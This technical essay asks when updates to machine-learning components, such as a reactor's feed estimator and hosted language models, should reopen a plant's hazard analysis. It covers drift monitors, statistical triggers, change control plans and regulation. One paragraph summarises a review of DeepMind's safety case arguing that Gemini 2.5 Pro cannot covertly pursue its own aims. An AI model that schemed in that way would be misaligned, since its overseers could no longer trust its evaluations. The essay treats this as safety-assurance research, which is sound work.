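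Bradley says that regulated laboratories remain responsible for revalidation even when the vendor controls the timing and content of the update. The US process safety rule similarly makes the employer responsible for managing changes.

The supplier is usually the only one who can see that the model has changed, but only the plant knows what its HAZOP relied on. OpenAI, for example, could not have known that a chemist's repeat sample mattered to a reactor. It seems reasonable to make the supplier responsible for reporting changes and the plant for judging them, but the law doesn't clearly require suppliers to report them. Abraham and Bucknall note that AI rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly saying when a supplier must disclose one. In Britain, participants in IChemE's 2024 roundtable found no regulatory framework for judging the safety of AI in plant control.

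They also worried about industry's dependence on a few technology companies, and cited the airport disruption caused by the CrowdStrike software failure. For a HAZOP, this dependence means that safeguards may not be independent. If the laboratory reader and a separate alarm adviser use the same supplier's model, one update could disable both on the same night, even though the drawings show them as unconnected.

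Until a supplier can promise notice of changes, the plant should not count the hosted model as part of a safeguard. Finding a change quickly would not be enough at the reactor, because unreacted feed can rise from 5% to the limit in under six hours. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise its problem with GPT-4o, and a daily test could take up to 24 hours to find a problem. Instead of relying on the model, the chemists could type the final figure into a form, and an ordinary program could display it.

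## What should trigger a new analysis?

A re-analysis trigger is an event or measurement that, by prior agreement, reopens the HAZOP. If a plant has not agreed on triggers before a model changes, the person who wants the new version in service will probably decide whether to reopen the study, as the engineer did when he installed the retrained estimator the same afternoon.

Published proposals use five kinds of trigger: a change to the model or system, a measured fall in performance, a change in use or surroundings, an incident or new knowledge, and the passage of time. Many of these lead only to more tests, which show whether a new version handles the cases already listed. A hazard analysis checks whether that list is still right. Rerunning the accuracy test at the reactor would not have shown that the estimator had learned from the analyser that was meant to check it.

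### A change to the model or the system

A change is usually the easiest trigger to notice, because someone decides to make it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists many changes that call for an impact analysis. These include updating control software, changing tools or network services, and replacing or recalibrating a sensor, as well as fine-tuning, replacing or continually adapting the model.

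A plant could easily overlook recalibration as a trigger. Suppose the reactor's cooling-water meter has read 3% low for two years, and a technician corrects it. The estimator was trained on the low readings. With the toy weights used earlier (−8 for heat and 12 for feed), its estimate now falls by about a quarter of a point, and the controller adds feed that the reactor doesn't need.

After the impact analysis, a minor change may need only regression tests, which repeat checks that the previous version passed. A change to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The framework doesn't define "core behaviour", so engineers could argue about whether almost any retraining changes it. It is clearer that a better average score alone doesn't justify an update, and the engineer at the reactor had no other justification.

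Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, deal with updates through the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After each update the developers must show four things:

- they followed their change-control procedure;
- the new version is not significantly worse than the previous version, or an alternative system, on safety tests;
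- the running safety indicators are within limits set beforehand;
- someone has revalidated and approved the updated case.

Nothing in this list requires a new hazard analysis, so an update could pass against an old list of hazards.

The second condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the old version fails one of 1,000 test cases and the new one fails four. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time, so a reviewer would find no significant difference even though the measured failure rate has quadrupled. Running fewer tests makes it easier for an update to pass. Lee and colleagues recommend a stricter test for comparing an AI system with the existing way of working, in which the developer must show with a stated confidence that any worsening is smaller than a set margin. That test would suit updates better, because an update with too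 little evidence would fail.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small increases in error add up. If the plant retrained the estimator every month and each retraining raised the average start-up error by 0.1 points, every comparison might pass. After a year the error would have risen from 0.6 to 1.8 points, the same as in the bad retraining described earlier. The plant should therefore compare each version with the one that the HAZOP team considered.

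Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, ask developers to state when their safety argument would stop being valid. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They want a safety case to name the model version, deployment and capability limits it covers, and to list explicit triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. They were concerned because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company was working to improve some of those abilities. They don't propose numerical thresholds.

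The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, makes a similar demand of the companies that sign it. They must update their report on a model's risks if further training or access to new tools materially changes what it can do. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. (The EU's AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, called "substantial modification".)

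### A fall in performance, or drift

The plant can also monitor how well the model works. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, requires developers to document numerical criteria, such as performance thresholds, for re-evaluating an application and perhaps retraining it. It leaves the values to be set for each application. If reliability falls below target or the input data change significantly, the developers must tell the users and, if necessary, update the application or shut it down in a controlled way.

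They distinguish two causes. In "model drift", an application becomes less reliable after retraining on data collected in operation. In "concept drift", outside conditions change, as when a face-recognition system trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has to recognize people wearing masks. For model drift, they want developers to test each retrained version on both the old and new data.

They suggest the algorithm ADWIN (adaptive windowing) as one way to detect drift automatically. At the reactor it could work like this:

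1. For each laboratory sample, record 1 if the estimate was more than one point out and 0 if it wasn't. Keep the recent records in a window.
2. Split the window at every possible place into an older and a newer part, and compare the two averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit ε, report drift and discard the older part.

In the version of the algorithm meant for practical use, the limit is

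ε = √(2σ²L / m) + 2L / (3m), with L = ln(2n / δ)

Here n is the number of records in the window, σ² is their variance, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. The size m is given by 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, so the limit shrinks as both parts grow.

Suppose the estimator is off by more than a point in 5% of samples for a year, and the rate then rises to 15%. With δ = 5%, the algorithm needs about 300 new samples, or 50 days of data, to detect the increase.

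A change confined to start-up might never trigger the alarm. Start-up supplies only 2% of the samples, so even if its miss rate rose from 5% to 95%, the overall rate would rise only 1.8 percentage points, from 5% to 6.8%. With one year of earlier records, the limit never falls below about three percentage points, so the alarm would not sound. The plant would need a separate monitor for start-up, just as it needed a separate accuracy limit.

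Monitoring the inputs gives faster warnings, because the plant records temperatures and flows every minute but tests only six samples a day. The warnings are harder to interpret, though. Cooling water gets warmer every summer, which might trigger an alarm each June without making the estimates any worse. Conversely, an impurity in the feed might slow the reaction while every reading stayed in its usual range.

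*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes five questions that the designers of any monitor should answer. For start-up at the reactor, the answers might be:

| What the monitor needs | Answer for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Assumption it checks | At start-up the estimate is wrong by 0.6 points on average, and is as often high as low |
| Signal and how often it arrives | Laboratory result minus estimate, six times in each start-up |
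| Threshold | Estimate more than 1.2 points low on average over the six samples |
| Response and deadline | Before the next restart, stop controlling the feed from the estimate at start-up, and retest the model |
| Who decides | Operations manager |

The threshold of 1.2 points is a compromise between false alarms and missed detections. If the old version's errors follow a normal distribution, and the six samples are so alike that they provide no more information than one would, the monitor would give a false alarm at about one start-up in 18, or once every two and a half years. It would detect the badly retrained version at its first start-up about four times in five. If the samples were more independent, both rates would improve.

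This monitor has the same blind spot as the laboratory check, so the plant still needs its reference samples.

Safety engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in a safety case, so when a measurement crosses its threshold, the team knows which part of the study is in doubt. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, uses these indicators, and Lee and colleagues include them among the evidence for an updated system.

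### How many demands a performance trigger needs

A trigger that counts failures directly is slow to fire when failures are rare. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a component to work. At the reactor, each laboratory sample can count as a demand because it shows whether the estimate was right at that moment.

Suppose the HAZOP team accepted a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands, and the plant wants to know whether the rate has doubled. It can make two mistakes, raising an alarm when nothing has changed or missing a real doubling. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of the first mistake and a 20% chance of the second. With the normal approximation, the number of demands required is

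N = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the doubled one. For p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002, N is about 80,000. In that many demands the plant would expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13. The approximation is slightly optimistic with so few failures, and an exact calculation gives about 91,000.

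Before relying on a new version of the model, the plant might want to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of N demands without a failure would be (1 − 0.0001)^N, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 demands. A run of 30,000 demands without a failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the failure rate.

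At six samples a day, the reactor would need these periods:

| Failure rate | Demands to detect a doubling | Time | Failure-free demands to show the rate is lower | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 790 | 4 months | 300 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 3.7 years | 3,000 | 16 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 37 years | 30,000 | 14 years |

These periods are minimums, because samples taken four hours apart often share the same conditions and so provide less information than independent samples would. A sequential test, which updates a running score after every demand and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, would detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 after roughly 50,000 demands on average, which is still more than 20 years.

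Every update restarts the count, because the earlier samples came from a different model. If the plant retrains the estimator each spring, it gets 2,190 samples from each version. Even a year without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 730. With monthly retraining, the limit would be about 1 in 60. On either schedule, the plant could never gather enough samples from one version to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

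Replaying old records is a partial solution. The estimator only turns readings into a number, so in a few minutes the engineer can feed it thousands of stored readings and compare its answers with the laboratory results. The engineer must exclude the records used for training. But a version that reads low would push the reactor to levels of unreacted feed that the old records hardly contain, so a replay can't show how it would perform there.

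A performance trigger should use a quantity that changes well before the failure it is meant to prevent. Measuring the size of errors reveals a problem much faster than counting failures. The start-up monitor would probably detect the bad retraining within one restart, long before there were enough dangerous estimates to calculate their rate.

### A change in use or surroundings

A plant may need a new analysis when it uses an unchanged model for a different job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists new tasks, new users, new ways of interacting with the machine, changed authority and a wider range of operating conditions among its reasons for an impact analysis. Barrett and colleagues treat a change in the scope of deployment as a trigger even if the model stays the same, because a safety argument covers a particular use. If the limits of that use aren't written down, nobody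 can tell when they have been exceeded. Barrett and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for describing the use only as "internal deployment", without saying which teams would use the model or whether the term covered the rest of Google.

The reactor's HAZOP specifies several conditions, and a change in any of them could trigger a new analysis: a target of 4% unreacted feed, a certain feed valve, samples every four hours and about seven restarts a year. If a manager proposes raising the target to 4.5%, the plant can recognise the trigger before the change is made. To detect a gradual rise in restarts, the plant has to count them, and it could agree to reopen the study after, say, 12 in any twelve months. If the true rate were still seven a year, that would happen by chance in about one year in twenty.

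Another possible trigger is an alarm that goes off when a reading falls outside the highest and lowest values in the estimator's training data. This check is simple, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings. For example, low heat removal occurs during start-up and a full feed rate occurs in steady running, but the two together might mean that the reaction has slowed and unreacted feed is accumulating.

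A change in how the plant uses a model usually requires the team to reopen the study, even if the model has not changed. Rerunning the old tests would only repeat the earlier results, which describe a use the plant has abandoned.

### An incident or new knowledge

An accident is an obvious reason to question a hazard study, but less serious events are more useful because they happen more often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries, times when a person had to correct the machine, and "unsafe successes", in which the machine completed its task dangerously. It also warns that a clean record does not prove safety, since people may have used the machine little, worked around its weaknesses or failed to report problems.

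A HAZOP contains the figures needed to decide how many near misses should trigger a new analysis. The study of the chlorine plant described earlier assumed one automatic shutdown a year, but there were about five. If the true rate had still been one a year, the chance of five or more in a given year would have been less than 0.4%. A rule that compared each year's count with the study's assumption would have triggered a new analysis long before the ten-year review.

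For rarer events, the plant has to act on the first one. The earlier calculation put dangerous estimates at one every ten years for the old estimator and about one a year for the retrained one. If the plant waited for two dangerous estimates in the same year, it would almost never have a false alarm, but it would miss the bad version in about three years out of four. Acting on the first would detect the bad version within a year 63% of the time and cause an unnecessary investigation about once a decade, which is acceptable.

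The framework's steps after an incident are, in order, to protect people and equipment, preserve the evidence, find the causes, correct them and test the correction before returning the machine to service. The HAZOP team then needs to compare the cause with the worksheet. If the worksheet lists the cause, correcting its estimated frequency may be enough. If it doesn't, the study has a gap, and the team should check for others.

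New knowledge can also trigger a new analysis, even when nothing has happened at the plant and its model and equipment are unchanged. After the research on emergent misalignment, for example, any plant with a fine-tuned operator adviser had a new deviation to consider. Someone has to follow the research to catch this kind of trigger.

The vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, and it calls for manufacturers to keep looking for them once the vehicles are on the road. Low readings from a learned component at start-up are a hazard of this type, because nothing in the component has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including measures during operation.

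### Elapsed time

A fixed interval triggers a new analysis even when nobody has noticed a change, which is why process plants revalidate their hazard analyses every five years. For learned components, Poretschkin and colleagues set the interval according to how fast conditions are likely to change. In their example, the developers of a system that detects road users might check once a year whether it recognises new kinds, such as people on e-scooters.

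The same reasoning gives an interval for checking the reactor's analyser. An error of about a third of a point would use up the safety margin. If experience with similar analysers suggests drift of up to 0.05 points a month, the plant should check the analyser against reference samples at least every six months, by which time it could be 0.3 points out. Five years would be far too long, although that interval may be reasonable for a pipe that corrodes slowly.

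The developers of the largest AI models have also used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a trigger. Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risks, from September 2023, required it to retest its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the dangerous level until its effective compute had grown sixfold.

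The HAZOP team used the same logic when it chose a sampling interval short enough for the next result to arrive before the reactor could reach the limit. The team could calculate the speed of the build-up from the size of the valve, but Anthropic (2026) admits in the published history of its policy that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead.

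The company also found a three-month interval between tests too short. One round finished three days late, which the company says gave its teams time to improve the tests. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

A comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 replaced this system. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. A new release doesn't by itself require a new report. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days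 from that judgement to publish an analysis.

This trigger uses the right baseline because it compares new models with the last ones analysed, so small improvements eventually add up to a significant one. But it depends on the company's judgement, whereas an outsider could in principle check a fourfold increase in compute. The regular report is a backstop that must cover changes in the company's safety measures since the previous report and any decisions to use internal models that would otherwise have escaped review. It therefore resembles a Delta HAZOP done at least twice a year.

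Barrett and colleagues describe a riskier use of intervals at Google DeepMind. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. That is safe only if capabilities can't rise from the alert threshold to the dangerous level within one interval, and Anthropic found it couldn't make that kind of prediction with confidence.

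### Which triggers reopen the study?

The proposals differ most in the work that follows a trigger. "Re-evaluation" can mean a few hours of automatic testing or months of analysis.

| Proposal | Trigger | Work that follows | New hazard analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Change to model, equipment, software or use; incident; new hazard | Impact analysis, then regression tests or a new system evaluation | Only if the impact analysis calls for it |
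| Lee and colleagues | Any update | Comparison with an earlier version, check of indicators, new approval | Not required |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Performance below threshold; scheduled check | Re-evaluation, perhaps retraining or shutdown | Not required by the trigger itself |
| Barrett and colleagues | Model update, jump in capability, wider deployment | Re-evaluation of the safety case | Likely, since the case rests on a list of hazards |
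| Anthropic | Significantly more capable model; three to six months | Published analysis of risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

None of these schemes was written for a HAZOP, so a plant would have to adapt any it used. A team that copied only the tests from Lee and colleagues would recheck its likelihoods but not its causes or safeguards, the worksheet columns that retraining on new data is most likely to invalidate.

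### Too often or too late

A late trigger leaves the plant running at a higher risk without anyone knowing. In the earlier calculation, the bad retraining raised the expected frequency of a runaway from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000, an increase of 0.0009 a year. If the plant found the problem only at a revalidation five years later, the added chance of a runaway would be about 1 in 220. With the start-up monitor, the exposure would usually last until the first restart, about seven weeks on average, and the added chance would be about 1 in 8,000. A start-up test before installation would have avoided the added risk.

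Triggers that fire too often do less visible harm. Anthropic's three-month interval put pressure on the quality of its tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as a way monitors can fail, and Barrett and colleagues name alert fatigue as a weakness of human oversight. If every monthly retraining reopened the reactor's HAZOP, the same specialists would meet twelve times a year, mostly to confirm that nothing had changed, and would probably start copying the previous month's worksheet.

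The plant can reduce both problems by separating routine testing from reopening the HAZOP study. Any update, false alarm or unusual reading would start automatic tests. These take little effort to run, so the triggers can be sensitive. The tests would run the current model on stored cases from the HAZOP, including start-ups and the faulty flow meter, and compare its results with those of the version the team originally considered. If a test failed, the team would reopen the study.

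Some events should go straight to the HAZOP team because no stored test could detect the problem:

- the model gets a new input, or becomes able to act on more equipment;
- a safeguard, such as the laboratory, supplies training data;
- someone proposes a new target, feed or operating range;
- an incident has a cause that the worksheet doesn't list;
- a safeguard comes to depend on the same supplier or computer as the model.

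An engineer can check an update against this list in a few minutes. Two items on it would have stopped the original retraining, which used laboratory data and would have failed the start-up test.

The scheme depends on the first study having listed the right cases. If the team never considered that an estimate swinging up and down could wear out a valve, no stored test will catch it. The plant therefore still needs a complete review at fixed intervals, which should be based on how often the model changes.

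## Can updates be approved in advance, or must the model be frozen?

A plant can decide in advance which model updates it will accept. It can forbid them all, approve a defined range, or let the model keep learning within fixed limits. If it allows updates, small losses that each pass inspection can add up over the years, as creeping change does in ordinary equipment.

### Freezing the model

A frozen model keeps the same weights until someone approves a replacement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) assumes a frozen model in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers only models that finish training before approval. The European Commission's draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, published for consultation in July 2025, is stricter. In critical uses, such as those that affect patient safety or product quality, it allows only static models,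 which do not adapt during use, and says manufacturers should not use large language models. A manufacturer could still replace a static model through change control.

The case for freezing the reactor's estimator is strong. The causes and likelihoods in the worksheet describe one version of the estimator, and freezing keeps that version in service. Freezing also lets evidence about that version build up, because no update restarts the count of failure-free samples. After five years without a failure, the plant could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 3,650, compared with 1 in 730 if it retrained the estimator every spring.

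But the plant still changes when the model is frozen. Suppose the cooling-water flow meter drifts upwards by 1% a year. With the toy weights used earlier (−8 for heat and 12 for feed), the estimate falls by 0.08 points a year. After five years the controller holds unreacted feed at about 4.4% while the display shows 4%. Retraining on recent laboratory results would remove most of this error, as would recalibrating the meter if someone noticed the drift.

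Freezing a model also means doing without improvements. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a developer who retrained a diagnostic model as patient records accumulated. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects, stayed at 57.4% for the frozen first version and reached about 95% for the updated versions. A plant would probably see a smaller gap, because the first version was trained on only about 20 records.

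In another of their simulations, freezing the model worked better. Conditions swung back and forth, so each new version looked better at some times and worse at others. The approval policy they tested ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, against 77.3% for the frozen model. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller, at 68.7% against 71.2%. Freezing is therefore safer when a version's recent performance is a poor guide to its future performance.

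A slow approval process can effectively freeze any model. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), a research director at a medical device company says the process can take up to a year and a half if a regulator considers a change substantial and asks for a clinical trial.

### A plan authorised in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only locked algorithms and to review each significant update separately. Since a law of December 2022, it has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. (The FDA now lists a version dated August 2025.) A plan for the reactor's estimator might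 look like this:

| Part | What the manufacturer documents | What the reactor's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The planned changes, and the characteristics and performance of the modified device | Retrain once a year with the same formula and inputs, on all laboratory results since commissioning |
| Modification Protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and install, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand | Average error no more than 3% of range at start-up and 2% in steady running, measured against a second analyser; repeat the faulty flow meter test; install during a shutdown and keep the old version |
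| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of carrying out the plan, and how to reduce the risks | A version that reads low lets unreacted feed build up; the temperature trip and the second analyser limit the harm |

This plan would have blocked the bad retraining on two grounds. The engineer used only the last twelve months of records, which the description doesn't allow, and the new version's start-up error was 9% of range.

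The FDA also accepts plans for updates that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. It recommends testing on data not used in training, generally from different sites. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a company needs a new submission if a change isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria. The FDA's guidance is not binding.

The US process safety rule for chemical plants doesn't provide for such plans. A plant might get a similar effect by writing the protocol's criteria into the estimator's specification, so that any version meeting them all would count as a replacement in kind. A regulator might reject this reading, since a specification normally describes an item, not how it was made.

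### A device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that looks in chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2. Version 2 adds a second network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can forcibly breathe out). If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

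The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of them and version 2 detected 37. Version 2 also correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, three more than version 1. The two versions gave different answers for ten patients, and these totals imply that eight answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Version 2 therefore lost less than 1% of version 1's correct answers, a far smaller share than in the language model updates described earlier. The new program still includes the old network, which probably helped.

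The plan's test allowed a large loss of performance. It required the researchers to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears) had fallen by more than ten percentage points. Sensitivity started at 41%, so a ten-point fall would mean missing nearly a quarter of the cases that version 1 detected. Version 2 did much better than this limit, but the company tested it on the patients it had used to validate version 1, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not an independent external validation.

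In HAZOP terms, the update added a new signal with its own deviations. For example, OTHER THAN forced vital capacity could mean that a clerk enters another patient's result. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report what happens when the value is missing, but they don't report testing a wrong value. They name two core components of the plan, the list of permitted changes and the protocol for making them. The impact assessment, where a manufacturer would be most likely to consider a wrong value, is not one of them.

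Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

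The EU's AI Act treats planned changes similarly. Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose.

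Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, it exempts changes that the provider predetermined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The initial assessment already covers these changes, and without the exemption a system that learned every day might need reassessing every day.

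Two updates with the same effect can therefore have different legal consequences. Retraining that lowers a model's accuracy below the Act's requirements is a substantial modification if it was unplanned, but not if the provider planned it and documented the resulting performance. This distinction makes sense only if the assessor examined the planned range carefully. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the FDA's plans and the AI Act also call for continuous monitoring of the model's predictions, against standards that the manufacturer describes before approval.

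These rules don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, to 2 August 2028.

### Letting the model learn within limits

A model in continual learning never has a finished version for an engineer to test. The plant can get round this by letting one copy learn while another controls the reactor. For the estimator, the procedure might be:

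1. A copy of the estimator learns from each laboratory result. It has no connection to the feed valve.
2. Once a month, the software freezes the copy as a candidate and runs it in shadow, which means that it calculates estimates from live readings while the current version stays in control.
3. If the candidate passes its tests, it takes control. The software limits its output to within half a percentage point of the estimate from the version that the HAZOP team considered, which keeps running alongside it.
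4. If a monitor raises an alarm, the plant rolls back, which means returning to the previous version.

The limit on outputs is the most useful part for the HAZOP, because it means the learning version can give a dangerous estimate (at least 2.7 points too low) only when the HAZOP version is at least 2.2 points too low. If errors of at least 2.2 points are three times as common as errors of at least 2.7 points, they occur 0.3 times a year instead of 0.1. With the same laboratory check and temperature trip, the expected frequency of a runaway then rises from once in 10,000 years to at most once in about 3,300 years, whatever the model learns, so the team can decide once whether to accept that figure.

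The half-point limit also means that if the plant drifts until the HAZOP version is a full point low, the learning version can correct only half of the error. The plant could trigger a re-analysis when the estimate stays at the limit for a week.

Shadow running tests a candidate on current conditions without risk, but the trial has to be long enough to include the conditions that matter, such as restarts. With seven restarts a year, a one-month trial would include none more than half the time, and waiting for three would take about five months on average. Even then, the trial wouldn't show what happens when the candidate controls the feed, because a candidate that reads low affects the reactor only once it is in control.

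Rollback works only if the old version still suits the plant. If the current version has adapted to the recalibrated cooling-water meter described earlier, returning to the previous version would bring back the quarter-point error that the recalibration caused. Rollback also can't remove unreacted feed that has already built up.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method that chooses how readily to approve updates. It tries a range of strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well so far. It can also withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, the average loss can't exceed this penalty plus a set margin, even when the developer proposes bad updates.

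This guarantee has two weaknesses at the reactor. It covers only the average over time, so if the cost and the margin added up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model could be completely wrong in one month out of ten. It also requires correct answers for a random sample of cases in every period, but the reactor has start-up samples only a few times a year.

Someone also has to check the tests if a model carries them out. A plant that let its laboratory-report reader keep learning might use a second language model to judge the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that judges built on different model families can share errors, though the evidence for this comes mainly from preprints. It adds that the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for validating such judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects. The equivalent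 for the report reader would be a chemist checking a sample of the answers by hand.

### How accepted updates add up

Small losses add up when a plant compares each version only with the one before it. If a model that warns operators of high unreacted feed detects 95% of true cases, and each monthly update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates could reduce detection to 83%. If the plant compares every update with the original version, with the same limit, detection can't fall below 94%, apart from statistical error.

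Researchers who test new drugs call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon looked for the same effect in the FDA's 2019 proposal for change control plans, which didn't say how a plan should decide whether to accept an update. In one simulation a developer proposed 200 updates. Each was 2.5 points worse than the version in use on one of two measures, sensitivity or specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. The tests allowed a loss of up to five points, and the measure that got worse alternated. These are the average results for the last approved version:

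| Approval policy | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing with the latest version lost about seven points on both measures, although every update improved one of them.

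A fixed reference is not always the best choice. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately declined and improved. The policy that compared each update only with the first version ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, because the first version was poor and the policy accepted nearly any version that was better. Comparing with the latest version gave 80.1%, and comparing with every approved version gave 79.9%. That last policy did well in both simulations but was slower to approve good updates in others. The plant needs the HAZOP version as a reference to keep its HAZOP study valid, and it can use the best later version as a second reference.

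Feng and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation, repeating each 50 times, so their results show that the decline can happen but not how often real developers propose updates like these. Crabtree and colleagues raise the same concern about real plans. After discussions with five practitioners, they write that it isn't clear how a plan would stop permitted changes from adding up to a substantial modification. The FDA's rules offer some protection. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan must use the older device as it was before any planned changes. The makers of Fibresolve likewise tested version 2 against the original.

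Even when every version is compared with a fixed reference, an unacceptable one can pass by chance. If engineers submit twelve versions that are all just beyond the tolerance, and test each at the usual 5% level on new data, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. Trying many versions on the same data is worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates, all tested on the same data. A harmful candidate passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% with it.

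Reusing test data over several years has a similar effect, because developers learn from each result which versions pass. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes telling developers only whether an update passed. A sequence of twelve pass-or-fail tests can then branch into at most 4,095 possible tests, so a statistician can divide the permitted error among them. Dividing 5% equally would leave about 0.001% for each test, a threshold almost no update would meet. The paper offers less wasteful ways to divide the error.

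Strict tests can block improvements when there is too little test data. Zhang, Wu and Qian keep the old model unless tests show, with a stated confidence, that an update is within tolerance on every group of cases. In their experiments on images of digits, there were too few test images to certify any update, so the rule always kept the old model, even when one update improved average accuracy.

The reactor would have the same problem at start-up. Suppose the plant counts how often an estimate is more than a point out, tolerates an increase of five percentage points, and wants an equally good version to pass 80% of the time. If the old and new versions disagree on one sample in ten, the test needs about 250 start-up samples, which would take about six years to collect at 42 a year. A plant that required this test would in effect freeze the model.

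Plants eventually have to replace the reference too, for instance when they repeat the HAZOP around a newer version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that the decline can then begin again, and calls for a recorded test of each new reference against the old one. These records make the total permitted loss explicit. If a plant changed the reference every five years and allowed a one-point loss each time, the model could lose three points in fifteen years.

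### Can a plan cover hazards that nobody has identified?

A test can detect only the problems that someone designed it to find. Zhang, Wu and Qian state that their guarantee does not cover groups of cases that nobody has identified, or future changes in conditions. The reactor's plan has the same gap as the stored tests described earlier. If nobody had foreseen that a swinging estimate could make the feed valve stick, every update could pass while the swings grew.

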